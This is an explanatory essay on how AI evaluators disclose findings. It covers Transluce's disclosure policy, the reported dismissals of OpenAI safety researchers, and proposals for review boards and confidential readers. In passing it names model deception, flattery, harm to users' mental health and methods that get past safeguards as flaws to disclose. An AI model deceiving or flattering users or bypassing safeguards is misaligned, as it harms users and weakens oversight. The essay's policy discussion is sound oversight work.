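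An evaluator that tests a public model without any special access can set its own rules for disclosure. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026, distinguishes two kinds of problem. One is a security vulnerability, a reproducible flaw that could soon help people do real harm and that the developer can feasibly fix, such as a method that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any subject. Transluce generally handles such a flaw by coordinated disclosure, as Anthropic did with HAWK, and waits no more than 60 days before publishing if the system is publicly available. It may agree to wait longer if the developer is trying in good faith to fix the problem.

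The other kind, behavioural flaws, includes deception, flattery and harm to users' mental health. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer about these flaws before publishing them. If nobody knows how to fix a flaw, waiting achieves little, and publishing it may help customers choose a safer product.

Under the 60-day rule, a developer can delay publication but can't prevent it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company's principles for assessors also included time to fix problems before the findings are published. This is compatible with the 60-day rule as long as the time has a limit.

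Transluce makes an exception for information hazards and may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially for downloadable models. It makes that decision alone, so the unilateralist's curse applies to it as much as to anyone else. In another exception, Transluce may give no advance notice to developers with a record of retaliating against researchers.

Binding agreements also override the policy, though Transluce promises to follow its spirit as far as a contract allows. Transluce's contract with OpenAI, announced eleven weeks later, forbids it to publish anything about internal models, after 60 days or at any other time. Evaluators who want more access have to accept limits on what they can say.

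### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees see more than any outside evaluator, and some will disagree with their company about what outsiders should know. On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation.

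OpenAI said it had investigated the three and found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose what each person had done (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also told NPR that it had not abandoned its safety commitment (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

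The researchers gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts online:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while he worked on it.
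- Wang said that the company's reason was her access to an executive's email. She had received it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable by humans. He said that he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

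They also denied leaking information to the press about a new OpenAI model.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish personnel files, but without them outsiders have only its word for its claim. The letter is more specific, though it comes from people defending their own conduct. Both accounts could also be partly true, if Korbak broke a rule that OpenAI hadn't yet made clear.

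A company has reason to be strict about leaks. If each of 1,000 employees has a one in a thousand chance of wrongly publishing a dangerous finding, the chance that at least one will is about 63%. But this argument is about public disclosure. Telling an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement is much less risky, and is necessary for an investigation.

METR had published its report on the break-in in late August, so the dismissals didn't suppress it. They are more likely to affect the next investigation. Korbak and colleagues worried that their former colleagues would become afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts, and they asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may do so. The contracts announced in November did this in part. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive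 conversation. That rule is clear, but it is unlikely to encourage employees who have complaints about management to come forward.

In this dispute OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breaches and imposed the penalty. State whistleblower law protects some reports to officials and managers, but SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late October twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. They also asked OpenAI to keep its pause on a model in place until independent oversight existed.

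### Review boards and confidential readers

Several people have proposed giving the full evidence to someone other than the developer or the public. Charnock and colleagues suggest that an evaluator with a serious concern go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the company's board or a similar oversight body. If neither dealt with it, the evaluator could send a largely unredacted report to a government body. The evaluator's contract would specify which body, how serious a concern had to be, and what would still be redacted.

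OpenAI's agreement with Transluce already lets Transluce take disagreements about access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted findings. OpenAI gives up little secrecy this way, and the evidence reaches people who may be able to act on it. Charnock and colleagues warn that such a body is useful only if it is independent enough and has the authority to compel action. The committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's own foundation, and the terms Transluce describes don't require it to tell the public what it thinks of a redaction.

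A government reader would be more independent of the company. The main objection is that developers admit evaluators voluntarily, and fewer would do so if an evaluator could report them to a regulator. Charnock and colleagues accept that such reporting may be hard to establish without a law. Illinois has taken a partial step with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. But the auditor doesn't necessarily decide whether a finding should be public.

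Sharing documents also creates a legal risk. Once an evaluator has a copy of an incident report, a court may order its disclosure in a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2020 US case in which a federal court compelled the release of an investigator's report on a data breach. They suggest that evaluators promise to warn the developer of any such demand, where the law allows, and ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. Without that protection, a developer's lawyers may advise it to put less in writing.

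For legislators, the simplest proposal is Liam Byrne's request to read METR's unredacted assessment in confidence. In Britain, members of the parliamentary Intelligence and Security Committee already read secret material about the intelligence agencies. They are bound by the Official Secrets Act and publish reports with the sensitive passages removed. A similar committee for AI would address the worry that a company can't hold politicians to a contract. A member who read something alarming could press ministers to act, but couldn't tell voters why.

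A permanent expert board could instead review disputed redactions. The Dutch academy of sciences proposed a similar board for biologists after the H5N1 dispute, but ministers turned it down. The American government's new review body for dangerous biology will have more influence than the NSABB did, because the government can refuse to fund the research. AI developers mostly spend their own money, so a board for AI would need legal authority or a contract that developers signed before seeing the results.

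Such a board would make wrongful secrecy more likely if findings needed its approval as well as the evaluator's and the developer's. It would make wrongful secrecy less likely if it could overrule a developer's redactions and if findings were published automatically when it missed a deadline.
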